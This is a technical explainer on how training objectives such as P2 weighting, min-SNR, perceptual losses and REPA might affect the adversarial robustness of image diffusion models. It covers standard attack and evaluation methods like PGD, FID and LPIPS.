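# Adversarial robustness of diffusion models and the effect of training objectives on it

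## What a diffusion model learns and what it means to attack one

A diffusion model is a generative model, used mostly for images, that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. At each step, a neural network called the denoiser takes the noisy image and predicts the noise in it. Like other neural networks, a denoiser can be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered on purpose to make the network fail. The alteration may be too small to see, or it may be large but still leave the image looking natural.

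Much of what a diffusion model learns is imperceptible detail. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) found that such detail took up more than half of the code length their models needed to store an image without loss. Some training objectives therefore favour the content that people do notice. For example, P2 weighting, introduced in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2022), gives less weight to noise levels that affect only imperceptible detail. Whether such an objective also makes a model more robust to attack is an open question. No published experiment appears to have attacked two diffusion models that differ only in whether they were trained with one, so most of the evidence is indirect.

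### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training begins by spoiling clean images. To bring an image $x_0$ to noise level $t$, one computes

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn separately for every pixel value, and $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as $t$ rises. Ho and colleagues rescale pixel values from the usual 0–255 to the range from −1 to 1 and use 1,000 noise levels. Each step adds noise of variance $\beta_t$, which grows linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, and $\alpha_t$ is the product of all the factors $1-\beta_s$ up to step $t$. (They write $\bar\alpha_t$ for this product; the notation here is that of Choi and colleagues.) Because the formula jumps straight to any level, training never has to run through the steps in order.

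The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, describes a noise level without reference to step numbers:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(t) = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}.$$

On the schedule just described, the SNR starts near 10,000, passes 1 at about step 260 and ends around 0.00004. It compares only the scale of the image with the variance of the noise, so photographs of fog and of a crowd have the same SNR at the same step, although the fog is much harder to make out.

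The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and returns a guess at $\epsilon$. Its training loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images and noise draws, with a weight $w_t$ for each noise level:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\right].$$

Maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of the training images requires $w_t$ to be proportional to $\beta_t/((1-\beta_t)(1-\alpha_t))$, which gives step 2 more than 25 times the weight of step 1,000. Ho and colleagues instead set every weight to 1, reasoning that removing a trace of noise from a nearly clean image is easy and that the network does better when training focuses on the harder noise levels. The first successful models therefore already departed from the likelihood weighting, and P2 weighting goes further in the same direction.

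The network learns to predict all the noise that separates $x_t$ from the clean image, not only the last step's increment, as *Generative Models* (2026) stresses. No network can recover that noise exactly from one noisy image, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy image. The best possible denoiser under squared error therefore returns the average noise over those clean images, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the best mean-square denoising direction. Even this denoiser has a loss above zero, and at heavy noise its prediction corresponds to a blurry picture.

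Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, since one follows from the other:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

However, an error in the predicted noise becomes an error in the predicted image that is $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}$ times as large, which is ten times as large at an SNR of 0.01 and a tenth as large at an SNR of 100. Anyone claiming that a denoiser is "more sensitive" at one noise level than at another must therefore specify which of the two outputs they mean.

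To generate an image, one draws pure noise $x_T$ and repeats the step

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

down to $t=1$. Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, which the last step leaves out, and $\sigma_t^2$ may simply equal $\beta_t$. The full chain calls the denoiser a thousand times, each time on the result of the call before, so a disturbance at one step can travel through all the later ones.

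### Editing an existing image

Sampling can start from a partly noised image instead of pure noise. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to an existing image up to some intermediate level $t_0$ and runs the sampling steps from there. The noise removes fine structure but leaves the overall layout, and the denoiser fills in new detail that looks like its training images. This turns a crude painting in coloured strokes into something like a photograph, with no retraining.

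The result depends on how much noise one adds. With $t_0$ measured as a fraction of the whole process, 0 returns the input and 1 gives a random picture unrelated to it. Meng and colleagues found that increasing $t_0$ between these extremes makes the output more realistic but less faithful to the input, and that values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked for reasonable inputs. An all-white image needed more noise because no realistic picture is close to it. Researchers also commonly use this editing method, called SDEdit, to test attacks by perturbing an image, editing it, and comparing the result with an edit of the clean original.

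### Pixel-space and latent models

So far $x_0$ has been a grid of pixel values. A diffusion model whose denoiser works directly on that grid is called a pixel-space diffusion model. Examples include Guided Diffusion, from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), and DeepFloyd IF, an open text-to-image system.

A latent diffusion model puts an encoder in front of the denoiser. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image into a code $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x_0)$, which is smaller along each side by a factor $f$. With $f=8$, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Training adds noise to the code and uses the same loss as before, with $z_t$ in place of $x_t$. A decoder turns the denoised code back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, the usual target of published attacks,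 is a latent diffusion model.

For an attacker, the difference is large. In a latent model, a change to the pixels passes through the encoder before noise is added and the denoiser receives the result, so the noise cannot mask the change from the encoder. The encoder also complicates comparisons of training objectives. Rombach and colleagues train the encoder and decoder partly with a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features of a neural network instead of pixel by pixel. A latent model of this design therefore contains a perceptual objective whatever weights its denoiser used, and comparing it with a pixel-space model does not separate the effect of that objective from the effects of compression and of having an encoder.

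### Adversarial perturbations

The standard account of adversarial attacks comes from work on image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set of changes that the attacker may make, then searches that set for the most harmful one. The usual limit is per pixel, so no pixel value may change by more than $\delta$, for instance 8/255, or 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. A change within this limit is a small perturbation. An unrestricted perturbation has no such small numerical limit and only has to keep the image natural-looking or preserve its meaning. Mądry and colleagues used the per-pixel limit but named better notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for research.

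Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches within the limit. Starting from the clean image $x^0$ or a random point near it, the attacker repeats

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\delta}\left[x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{adv}}(x^k)\right)\right].$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the attack loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every value moves by the same small amount $\eta$. Then $\Pi_\delta$ brings any value more than $\delta$ from the original back to that limit. Superscripts count attack steps, and subscripts count noise levels. PGD is still the usual benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). PGD needs the gradient, so it requires full access to the model's weights or to a similar model.

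For a classifier, $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the classification loss. A diffusion model has no label to get wrong, and so attackers commonly borrow the training loss. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, write it for pixel-space models as

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy version of the perturbed image $x$. For latent models the code $\mathcal{E}(x)$ takes the place of $x$. Training lowers this quantity by changing the weights; the attack raises it by changing the image. Since both $t$ and $\epsilon$ are random, the attacker has to average the gradient over many draws, a practice known as expectation over transformation (EOT). And the loss is only a stand-in for what the attacker is after. It measures single denoising steps at random noise levels, whereas the harm, if there is any, shows up at the end of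 a whole chain of them.

The noise is much larger than a typical perturbation. A limit of 8/255 of the full range is about 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1. By step 300 of the 1,000-step schedule, the factor $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ has reduced this to 0.04, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.78, about twenty times as large. The perturbation could still matter, because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, whereas an attacker can arrange thousands of tiny changes into one pattern. A denoiser that combines information across the image may detect that pattern.

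Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds the worst case by restarting it 100,000 times around each of five images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. But they studied classifiers that process small images in a single pass. A diffusion model produces its result through a long chain of random steps, so the conjecture may not hold for it.

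### Measuring the damage

With no wrong label to count, experimenters compare pictures, usually with FID and LPIPS.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), which introduced it, passes both sets through a classifier called Inception, takes the activations of a late layer, and treats each set as a Gaussian cloud with mean $m$ and covariance $C$. Then

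$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

and lower means more alike. FID shows how much loss weighting can matter for image quality. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the noise-predicting model of Ho and colleagues scored 13.51 with the likelihood weights and 3.17 with all weights equal.

Lower FID is normally better, but in attack studies a rise in FID counts as success for the attacker. The absolute values in these studies mean little. The original work generated 50,000 images for each measurement, while Xue and Chen edited test sets of 400 to about 1,000 images, and their models' FID on clean inputs ranged from 44 to 186. The meaningful measure is the change in FID that an attack causes within a single model.

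LPIPS compares two individual images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, run both through a network, normalise the features $y^l$ at each layer $l$, and add up the weighted squared differences:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|\omega_l\odot\left(\hat{y}^l_{hw}-\hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}\right)\right\|^2.$$

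$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer, and $\omega_l$ holds one weight per feature channel. The weights were fitted to human judgements in which people saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and picked the one closer to the original. Before fitting, distances based on the features of standard classification networks matched people's choices 67 to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for plain pixel distance and a ceiling of 74% set by people's agreement with one another. The features therefore track perception modestly better than pixels do on small patches. The same kind of features also serve as a perceptual loss in training. If a model trained with such a loss looks robust by LPIPS, confirming the result with a measure that does not use these features would make it more convincing.

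### Five meanings of robustness

"Robustness of a diffusion model" can refer to at least five properties, which differ in what the attacker is allowed to change and what counts as a failure. Attacks through the text prompt, which do not change the image, are out of scope.

Most published attacks perturb an image that somebody wants to edit or imitate. The attacker can change the image before it reaches the model, usually within a per-pixel limit, but cannot control the random noise that the editor will draw later. The attack succeeds if the edit is chaotic or the imitation no longer resembles the source. The attacker is often an artist who perturbs her own work before publishing it so that others cannot copy her style, so a robust model works against her interests. Imitation techniques such as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on a handful of images, and Textual Inversion, which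 learns a new "word" for them, train on the perturbed images. Some of the damage can therefore happen during this training rather than during denoising.

An attacker could instead alter the intermediate states $x_t$ during sampling, at one or more steps. The attack succeeds if the final image differs from the one the same random draws would otherwise have produced, or if a whole batch of images gets worse. Few outsiders would have the access to do this, so the attack is more useful as a worst-case model of the errors that accumulate without an attacker. These errors build up because each step works on the imperfect output of the previous one.

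A diffusion model can also serve as a classifier by picking the label under which it denoises an image with the least error. The attacker controls the image and succeeds if the model picks the wrong label.

Purification uses the diffusion model to clean up an image before another network classifies it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to the incoming image up to a level $t^*$ and then denoises it, which applies SDEdit as a defence. The paper proves that the distributions of clean and perturbed images grow more alike as noise is added. But the noise also erases content, so $t^*$ has to be large enough to remove the perturbation and small enough to preserve the content. In the paper's example with a perturbation limit of 16/255, $t^*$ is 0.3. The attacker again controls the input image. In a strict test, the attacker also knows the purifier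 and the classifier and computes gradients through both. The defence fails if the classifier gives the wrong answer, even if the purified image looks clean.

Contaminated training data change the model's weights, whereas editing, sampling, classification and purification all keep the weights fixed and vary an input. An attacker may control some of the training images, or the dataset may be contaminated without any attacker. The model fails if, once trained, it generates the wrong things from ordinary inputs. Resistance to contamination is a property of the training procedure, so tests on a finished denoiser do not measure it.

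Improving robustness in one of these senses does not necessarily improve it in another. A more robust encoder would protect a latent model's edits but not the images it generates from pure noise, because that process does not use the encoder. A diffusion classifier relies on small differences between the denoising errors under different labels, so a perturbation could change the predicted label without visibly changing any denoised image. Purification can fail similarly if the cleaned image looks faithful to the original but keeps a trace of the perturbation that affects the next network. Loss weighting could also help in one sense but not another. A denoiser trained with little weight on nearly clean images might learn less of the corrupted fine detail in a dirty training set, but it could still overreact to a small perturbation at those noise levels, because training did the least to shape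 its response there.

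## Training objectives that favour what people notice

A training objective can favour visible content through the weight it gives each noise level, the way the loss compares a prediction with the truth, or an encoder that discards imperceptible detail before the denoiser receives the image. Researchers developed these methods to improve image quality or reduce the compute needed for training. Any effect on robustness would be a side effect and would depend on what each objective changes.

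### The noise levels at which content disappears

Choi and colleagues first measured how much noise it takes to hide what a picture shows. They made three noisy images from two different face photographs, two from the first with separate noise draws and one from the second. At each noise level they measured the LPIPS distance between noisy copies of the same photograph and between noisy copies of different photographs. They averaged the results over 200 such triplets.

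Under light noise, copies of the same photograph are much closer together than copies of different photographs. Under heavy noise the two distances are equal, because no recognisable content is left to distinguish the photographs. This content disappears as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) falls from 1 to 0.01.

That test involved only photographs and noise. Choi and colleagues then applied SDEdit with a trained diffusion model, starting from different noise levels. Results that started from an SNR above 1 looked identical to the original. Those that started between 0.01 and 1 shared recognisable content with it, and those that started below 0.01 kept only coarse features such as the overall colours.

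They therefore divided the noise levels into a coarse stage (SNR below 0.01), a content stage (0.01 to 1) and a clean-up stage (above 1). On the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, the clean-up stage covers roughly the first 260 of the 1,000 steps, and the content stage runs from there to about step 675.

Choi and colleagues infer from this that the model learns only imperceptible detail in the clean-up stage, because a denoiser can repair a noisy pixel from its neighbours without any knowledge of faces. In the other stages, they suggest, it has to supply content that the noise has hidden. They call this a hypothesis, and it is reasonable, but they tested only what survives the noise and what the model can restore, and did not look inside the network to see what it had learned.

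### P2 weighting

P2 weighting lowers the weight of the clean-up stage. Its formula is

$$\lambda'_t = \frac{\lambda_t}{(k+\mathrm{SNR}(t))^{\gamma}},$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the standard weighting, the one that makes every $w_t$ in the training loss equal to 1. P2 therefore amounts to setting $w_t = 1/(k+\mathrm{SNR}(t))^{\gamma}$. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weight falls as the image gets cleaner, and $\gamma=0$ gives back equal weights. The constant $k$ keeps the weight from exploding when the SNR is close to zero. Choi and colleagues set $k$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5 or 1.

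With both set to 1, the weight is 0.990 at an SNR of 0.01, 0.5 at an SNR of 1, and 0.0099 at an SNR of 100, so a nearly clean image counts for about a hundredth of what it did before. Summed over the linear schedule, the clean-up stage's share of the total weight falls from 26% to 7%, while the content stage's share rises from 41% to 48% and the coarse stage's from 33% to 45%. Despite its name, P2 moves more of the weight it takes from imperceptible detail to the coarse stage, where the model learns things like global colour, than to recognisable content.

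Choi and colleagues trained models with and without P2 weighting on the same datasets. With 1,000 sampling steps, P2 lowered FID from 7.86 to 6.92 on FFHQ, a set of face photographs, and from 9.60 to 6.95 on CUB, a set of bird photographs. On MetFaces, which has only about 1,000 images, FID fell from 44.34 to 36.80 with 250 steps. The researchers suppose that wasting capacity on imperceptible detail is especially harmful when data are scarce. The gain depended on the architecture, and in one variant with a different type of residual block, FID fell only from 47.62 to 47.37.

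When $\gamma$ exceeded 2, the generated images contained visible noise, which Choi and colleagues attributed to the near-zero weight on the clean-up stage. At $\gamma=2$, the weight at an SNR of 100 is already only 0.0001. Sampling always ends with the clean-up steps, so a denoiser that has barely trained on them leaves noise in the image. An objective that favours perceptible content therefore still has to give some weight to imperceptible detail.

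### Min-SNR and a common notation for weightings

In *Efficient Diffusion Training via Min-SNR Weighting Strategy*, Hang, Gu and colleagues (2023) arrived at similar weights without considering perception. They fine-tuned a model on a narrow band of noise levels, for instance steps 100 to 200, and measured the error at the other levels. The error tended to fall at neighbouring levels and often rose at distant ones. Since one network serves all noise levels, training at one level can undo progress at another, and they wanted weights that would reduce this conflict.

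Their min-SNR weighting is $w_t=\min\{\mathrm{SNR}(t),\gamma\}$ for a network that predicts the clean image. For a network that predicts the noise, the same weighting becomes

$$w_t = \min\left\{\frac{\gamma}{\mathrm{SNR}(t)},\,1\right\},$$

with $\gamma=5$ by default. Every level with an SNR below 5 keeps its full weight, and an SNR of 100 gets 0.05, five times as much as under P2.

On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the benefit depended on what the network predicted. After a million training steps, min-SNR lowered FID from 8.33 to 4.28 for a network predicting the clean image, but only from 4.21 to 4.14 for one predicting the noise. The paper's headline 3.4-fold training speedup comes from clean-image prediction. The paper's best FID, 2.06 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, was a record in March 2023, but later methods have beaten it.

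Error at each noise level is a more relevant measure for robustness, because it shows whether the weights change what the denoiser learns about nearly clean images. For clean-image prediction, Hang and colleagues found that min-SNR gave lower training error than the alternatives in every noise range they plotted, including the cleanest. *Unmasking Bias in Diffusion Model Training* (2023) tested a more extreme choice, weighting the noise-prediction loss by $1/\mathrm{SNR}$. The error on nearly clean images was much larger than under any other weighting in the comparison, and the error under heavy noise was no lower than with the milder weight $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}$. The generated images were very poor, and training with this weighting diverged in Hang and colleagues' experiments.

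Setting $k=0$ and $\gamma=1$ in the P2 formula gives the $1/\mathrm{SNR}$ weighting. With $k=1$, the weights on nearly clean images are almost the same, but those on the noisiest images stay near 1 instead of rising into the thousands. P2 is therefore much milder. The two papers establish that weighting can degrade a denoiser on nearly clean images, and that down-weighting those images does not necessarily do so. Both measured ordinary denoising error, which is weak evidence of how the denoiser responds to a perturbation designed to increase that error.

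Comparing weightings across papers is awkward because authors use different noise schedules and prediction targets. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, put them into one form. With $u=\ln \mathrm{SNR}$, the loss becomes

$$L_w = \frac{1}{2}\int w(u)\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_u,u)\|^2\right]du,$$

where $x_u$ is the image at that noise level. Apart from its endpoints, the schedule has dropped out. It still affects how noisy the gradient estimates are during training, but two objectives with the same $w(u)$ have the same loss. The likelihood bound corresponds to $w(u)=1$ throughout. Equal weights on noise prediction correspond to $\mathrm{sech}(u/2)$ if the schedule is the widely used cosine one, in which $\alpha_t$ falls roughly along a cosine curve. P2 divides that by $(1+e^u)^\gamma$, and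 min-SNR multiplies it by $\min(1,\gamma e^{-u})$.

The table evaluates these formulas at three noise levels, scaled so that each weighting equals 1 at an SNR of 1.

| Objective | SNR 0.01 | SNR 1 | SNR 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise prediction, equal weights, cosine schedule | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| P2, $\gamma=1$, cosine schedule | 0.39 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Min-SNR, $\gamma=5$, cosine schedule | 0.20 | 1 | 0.01 |
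| Velocity prediction (cosine schedule) or flow matching | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

In velocity prediction, the network predicts a fixed mixture of noise and image. In flow matching, a related method, it learns the direction that leads from noise to an image. Both favour heavily noised images over nearly clean ones, and more so than equally weighted noise prediction, although neither is usually described as a perceptual objective. Experiments that compare a "standard" model with a P2 model therefore need to specify the standard model's prediction target and schedule, since a difference in either could affect the result.

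Kingma and Gao also prove that if the weight never decreases as noise increases, minimising the loss is the same as maximising the likelihood bound on images augmented with Gaussian noise. This result applies to velocity prediction and flow matching, but not to P2 and min-SNR, because their weights drop again under the heaviest noise.

### Comparing features instead of values

Loss weighting changes how much errors count at each noise level, but the loss still measures them value by value. Lin and Yang (2024) argue in *Diffusion Model with Perceptual Loss* that this measure is flawed because squared error treats pixels as independent. Under squared error, the image closest to several faces is their pixel-by-pixel blend, which does not look like a real face. Under a better distance measure, the closest image would be a new, intermediate face.

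Their self-perceptual objective takes that distance from the diffusion model itself. They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ordinary squared error for 60,000 steps, then made a frozen copy of it. The original went on training for another 50,000 steps with the new loss in place of the old one. Because Stable Diffusion is a latent model, the procedure works on codes:

1. Add noise $\epsilon$ to a clean code $z_0$ to reach level $t$, and run the trainable denoiser on the result.
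2. Convert its prediction into an estimated clean code $\hat z_0$ and an estimated noise $\hat\epsilon$.
3. Draw a new noise level $t'$ at random. Combine $z_0$ with $\epsilon$ at that level to get $z_{t'}$, and $\hat z_0$ with $\hat\epsilon$ to get $\hat z_{t'}$.
4. Run both through the frozen copy and record the activations $p$ of its middle block.
5. Minimise the squared distance between the activations, $\|p(\hat z_{t'},t')-p(z_{t'},t')\|^2$.

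The noise level has to change because, at the old level $t$, the estimated code and noise always add up to the denoiser's original input. Both inputs to the frozen copy would then be identical, however bad the prediction was.

Lin and Yang generated images for 10,000 captions from COCO, a set of captioned photographs. With 50 sampling steps, the self-perceptual loss lowered FID from 29.63 to 24.42. The same starting noise produced much the same content and layout with either loss, so the loss mainly affected how realistic the images looked. The comparison is slightly uneven because the self-perceptual model was trained for 50,000 more steps, though they report training both models to convergence.

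The self-perceptual loss improved results less than classifier-free guidance, a standard sampling technique that runs the denoiser with and without the text prompt and exaggerates the difference. Guidance, with a correction that rescales its output, lowered the squared-error model's score to 18.67, while the self-perceptual model with guidance never got below 20.65. Lin and Yang present their loss as evidence that the choice of objective matters, not as a final solution.

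The self-perceptual model's intermediate predictions contained a faint grid pattern, which the paper attributes to the way the frozen network shrinks its feature maps. A feature-based loss penalises only errors that change the chosen features, and here it did not prevent a regular pixel-level pattern. Perceptual training therefore does not automatically suppress structured errors that people would dislike.

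### The latent perceptual loss adds detail back

Berrada Ifriqi, Astolfi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* that the denoiser in an ordinary latent diffusion model is trained without the decoder that turns its codes into pixels. Squared error on the code treats every entry as equally important, but the decoder responds to some entries far more than to others. They also describe the codes as highly irregular, meaning that a small change to a code can greatly change the decoded picture. They use this to motivate their method and do not test it with an attack, but it is directly relevant to how a small disturbance might grow.

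Their latent perceptual loss runs the decoder during training. They compute the estimated clean code $\hat z_0$ from the denoiser's output, pass both $\hat z_0$ and the true code $z_0$ through the decoder, and collect features at several depths. They normalise both sets of features with the statistics of those from $\hat z_0$, mask out extreme values, and sum the squared differences, giving less weight to higher-resolution layers because the differences there are naturally larger. They add the result to the usual diffusion loss.

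The improvement depends on how the loss is computed. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, the full loss lowered FID from 4.88 to 3.79, but normalising the two sets of features separately lowered it only to 4.79. Comparing only the final decoded pixels, not intermediate features, made the model worse than using no extra loss. On CC12M, a set of captioned web images, FID at the same resolution fell from 8.79 to 7.27. A model trained by flow matching showed a similar gain, from 4.54 to 3.61.

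These comparisons isolate the effect of the objective unusually well. A single model was trained for 600,000 steps, then trained further both with and without the perceptual loss, for the same number of steps in each case.

Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues apply the latent perceptual loss only when the SNR exceeds a threshold, partly to save memory, whereas P2 reduces the weight on high SNRs. The two also differ in their effect on detail. With the latent perceptual loss, generated images contained more high-frequency signal (fine texture and sharp edges). Their finest frequencies matched those of real photographs more closely, though their middle frequencies matched somewhat less well. This perceptual objective increases fine detail because people notice when texture is missing. An argument that perceptual objectives make a denoiser ignore fine detail, and therefore small perturbations, would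 not apply to it.

Choi and colleagues trained and compared their models at 256 by 256 pixels, and the boundaries between their stages, at 0.01 and 1, probably shift at other resolutions. A larger image has more pixels showing the same object, so hiding the object takes more noise. When Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues doubled the image resolution, the same threshold gave inconsistent results, and they had to rescale it to keep the uncertainty per patch constant.

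### An encoder that removes detail first

A latent diffusion model deals with imperceptible detail before its denoiser is trained. Rombach and colleagues point out that lowering a loss weight does not reduce the computation needed for training, since the network must still process every pixel. They first train an autoencoder's encoder and decoder together, then keep both fixed while training the denoiser on the codes. Hang and colleagues used an autoencoder whose codes contain 48 times fewer numbers than the images.

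Besides the perceptual loss, the autoencoder's training uses a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell patches of real images from patches of reconstructions, while the autoencoder learns to make them indistinguishable. This helps avoid the blurry reconstructions that pixel-by-pixel losses alone would give. Training also keeps the codes from spreading too widely, either by slightly penalising departures from a standard normal distribution or by restricting the codes to a fixed set of vectors. Papers often call the discriminator part an "adversarial" loss because the two networks compete. This differs from adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to raise its loss.

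The amount of compression affects both training speed and image quality. Rombach and colleagues trained models with the same number of parameters for the same number of steps and varied only the factor by which the encoder shrinks each side of the image. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well. With a factor of 1 or 2, training was slow because the denoiser still had to process most of the imperceptible detail. With a factor of 32, the encoder discarded too much information, and image quality stopped improving early. After two million steps, the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points better than the pixel-space model. Rombach and colleagues warn that the autoencoder can limit accuracy in tasks that need fine precision in pixel space.

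An encoder trained this way learns which details of ordinary images it can drop without the reconstruction looking wrong. The loss does not require it to drop adversarial perturbations as well, so an attacker can target the encoder directly. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) changes the autoencoder's training task by hiding parts of the image and having the network predict them. The resulting codes group images first by object and then by finer patterns such as fur, so they are organised more by what people see. This still concerns natural images, not deliberately altered ones.

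### Borrowing features from a vision model

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used perceptual knowledge from non-generative networks to train diffusion models. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, REPA, which uses the vision network DINOv2. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and its features separate kinds of objects much better than a diffusion model's own features.

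During training, DINOv2 processes the clean image and produces a feature vector $y^n$ for each of $N$ patches. The denoiser processes the noisy version, and a small extra network $g$ maps its hidden state $h_t^n$ for the same patch into the space of DINOv2's features. The alignment loss rewards similarity between them:

$$L_{\mathrm{REPA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\!\left(y^n,\,g(h_t^n)\right)\right].$$

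Training adds this alignment term, multiplied by a constant, to the usual diffusion loss. Aligning only the first few blocks of the denoiser is enough, and it leaves the later blocks free to model high-frequency detail.

With REPA, the large model SiT-XL needed fewer than 400,000 training steps to match the unmodified version's performance after seven million. In the final comparison, with guidance, REPA improved FID from 2.06 to 1.80, and restricting guidance to part of the sampling process lowered it to 1.42.

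REPA comes closest of these objectives to rewarding some kind of stability. Yu and colleagues train the hidden states to predict features of the clean image that stay the same however much noise is added. Stability under this noise does not imply adversarial robustness, because the noise is random and Gaussian and an attacker's perturbation is neither. The alignment also applies to hidden states near the input, while the later blocks still have to recover the fine detail that those features leave out.

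More recent methods use features from vision networks in other parts of the model. According to *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), RAE replaces the learned encoder with a frozen vision network such as DINOv2, trains only a decoder, and runs diffusion on the vision features. The paper's own method, RECON, gives the denoiser vision features as an additional input. The denoiser trains with real features but receives predicted ones during generation, which it was not trained to handle. RAE still has an encoder to attack, but its weaknesses may differ from those of the learned encoder.

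Models like these also combine several perceptual choices. SiT-XL with REPA uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, adds the alignment loss, and predicts velocity, which lowers the relative weight of nearly clean images. Comparing it with an older model therefore could not isolate the effect of any one choice.

### What the experiments measured

All of these papers judge success mainly by the quality of generated images, using FID and often a few related scores, such as those for diversity or how well the image fits the prompt. The main experiments of Choi, Hang, Lin and Yang, Berrada Ifriqi, Rombach and their colleagues contain no adversarial inputs. Yu and colleagues set out to test training speed, scaling with model size, and the choice of vision network. The word "robust" occurs in this literature with another meaning. Hang and colleagues vary $\gamma$ from 1 to 20 in their "robustness analysis"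 and find that FID hardly changes, and Choi and colleagues test whether P2 helps across architectures and numbers of sampling steps.

A better FID is only weak evidence of robustness to attacks. FID measures the quality of images generated from random noise without an attacker, so a denoiser could score very well and still overreact to a chosen perturbation. But the papers did produce pairs of models that differ in little besides their objective, which a robustness experiment would need. Choi and colleagues released their code and models, and Lin and Yang put their self-perceptual version of Stable Diffusion online. Attacking such a pair would take far less compute than training one.

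## Why a perceptual objective might or might not change sensitivity

Until someone attacks such a pair of models, the case for an effect rests on an argument from three premises, which all sound reasonable but need qualification. The first is that small adversarial perturbations seem to be a kind of imperceptible detail, because people cannot see them. The second is that perceptual objectives make a model learn less about imperceptible detail. The third is that a model should react less to detail it has learned less about. Together, they imply that perceptual training should make a diffusion model harder to disturb.

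### How much noise hides a small perturbation

A perturbation limit of 8/255, or 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1, equals the size of the diffusion noise relative to the image at an SNR of about 254. The linear schedule reaches this SNR around step 16 of 1,000, deep in the clean-up stage. At that step, P2 weighting with $\gamma=1$ assigns a weight of only 0.004. Judged by its size at each pixel, the perturbation is therefore the kind of detail to which P2 gives little weight.

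But a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and a pattern spread over all of them can survive noise that swamps each one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Let $v$ be the perturbation written as one long vector. The noisy versions of the clean image and of the perturbed image form two Gaussian clouds with the same variance, $1-\alpha_t$, and with centres separated by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,v$. The standard formula for two such Gaussians gives

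$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\alpha_t\|v\|^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)} = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}{2}\,\|v\|^2.$$

This is a direct calculation from the noising formula, not a published finding about diffusion models. If every value changes by the full 0.063, $\|v\|^2$ is about 774. The table also converts the divergence into the success rate of an ideal observer who knows both images and must guess which one was noised.

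| SNR | KL divergence | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 254 | 98,304 | practically 100% |
| 1 | 387 | practically 100% |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.39 | 67% |

Noise alone therefore begins to hide the perturbation only around the boundary of the coarse stage. Throughout the clean-up stage and most of the content stage, the noisy image still contains information about the perturbation that a network could use. The figures are an upper limit, because a denoiser does not know the clean image and must separate the perturbation from everything else that might be in the picture.

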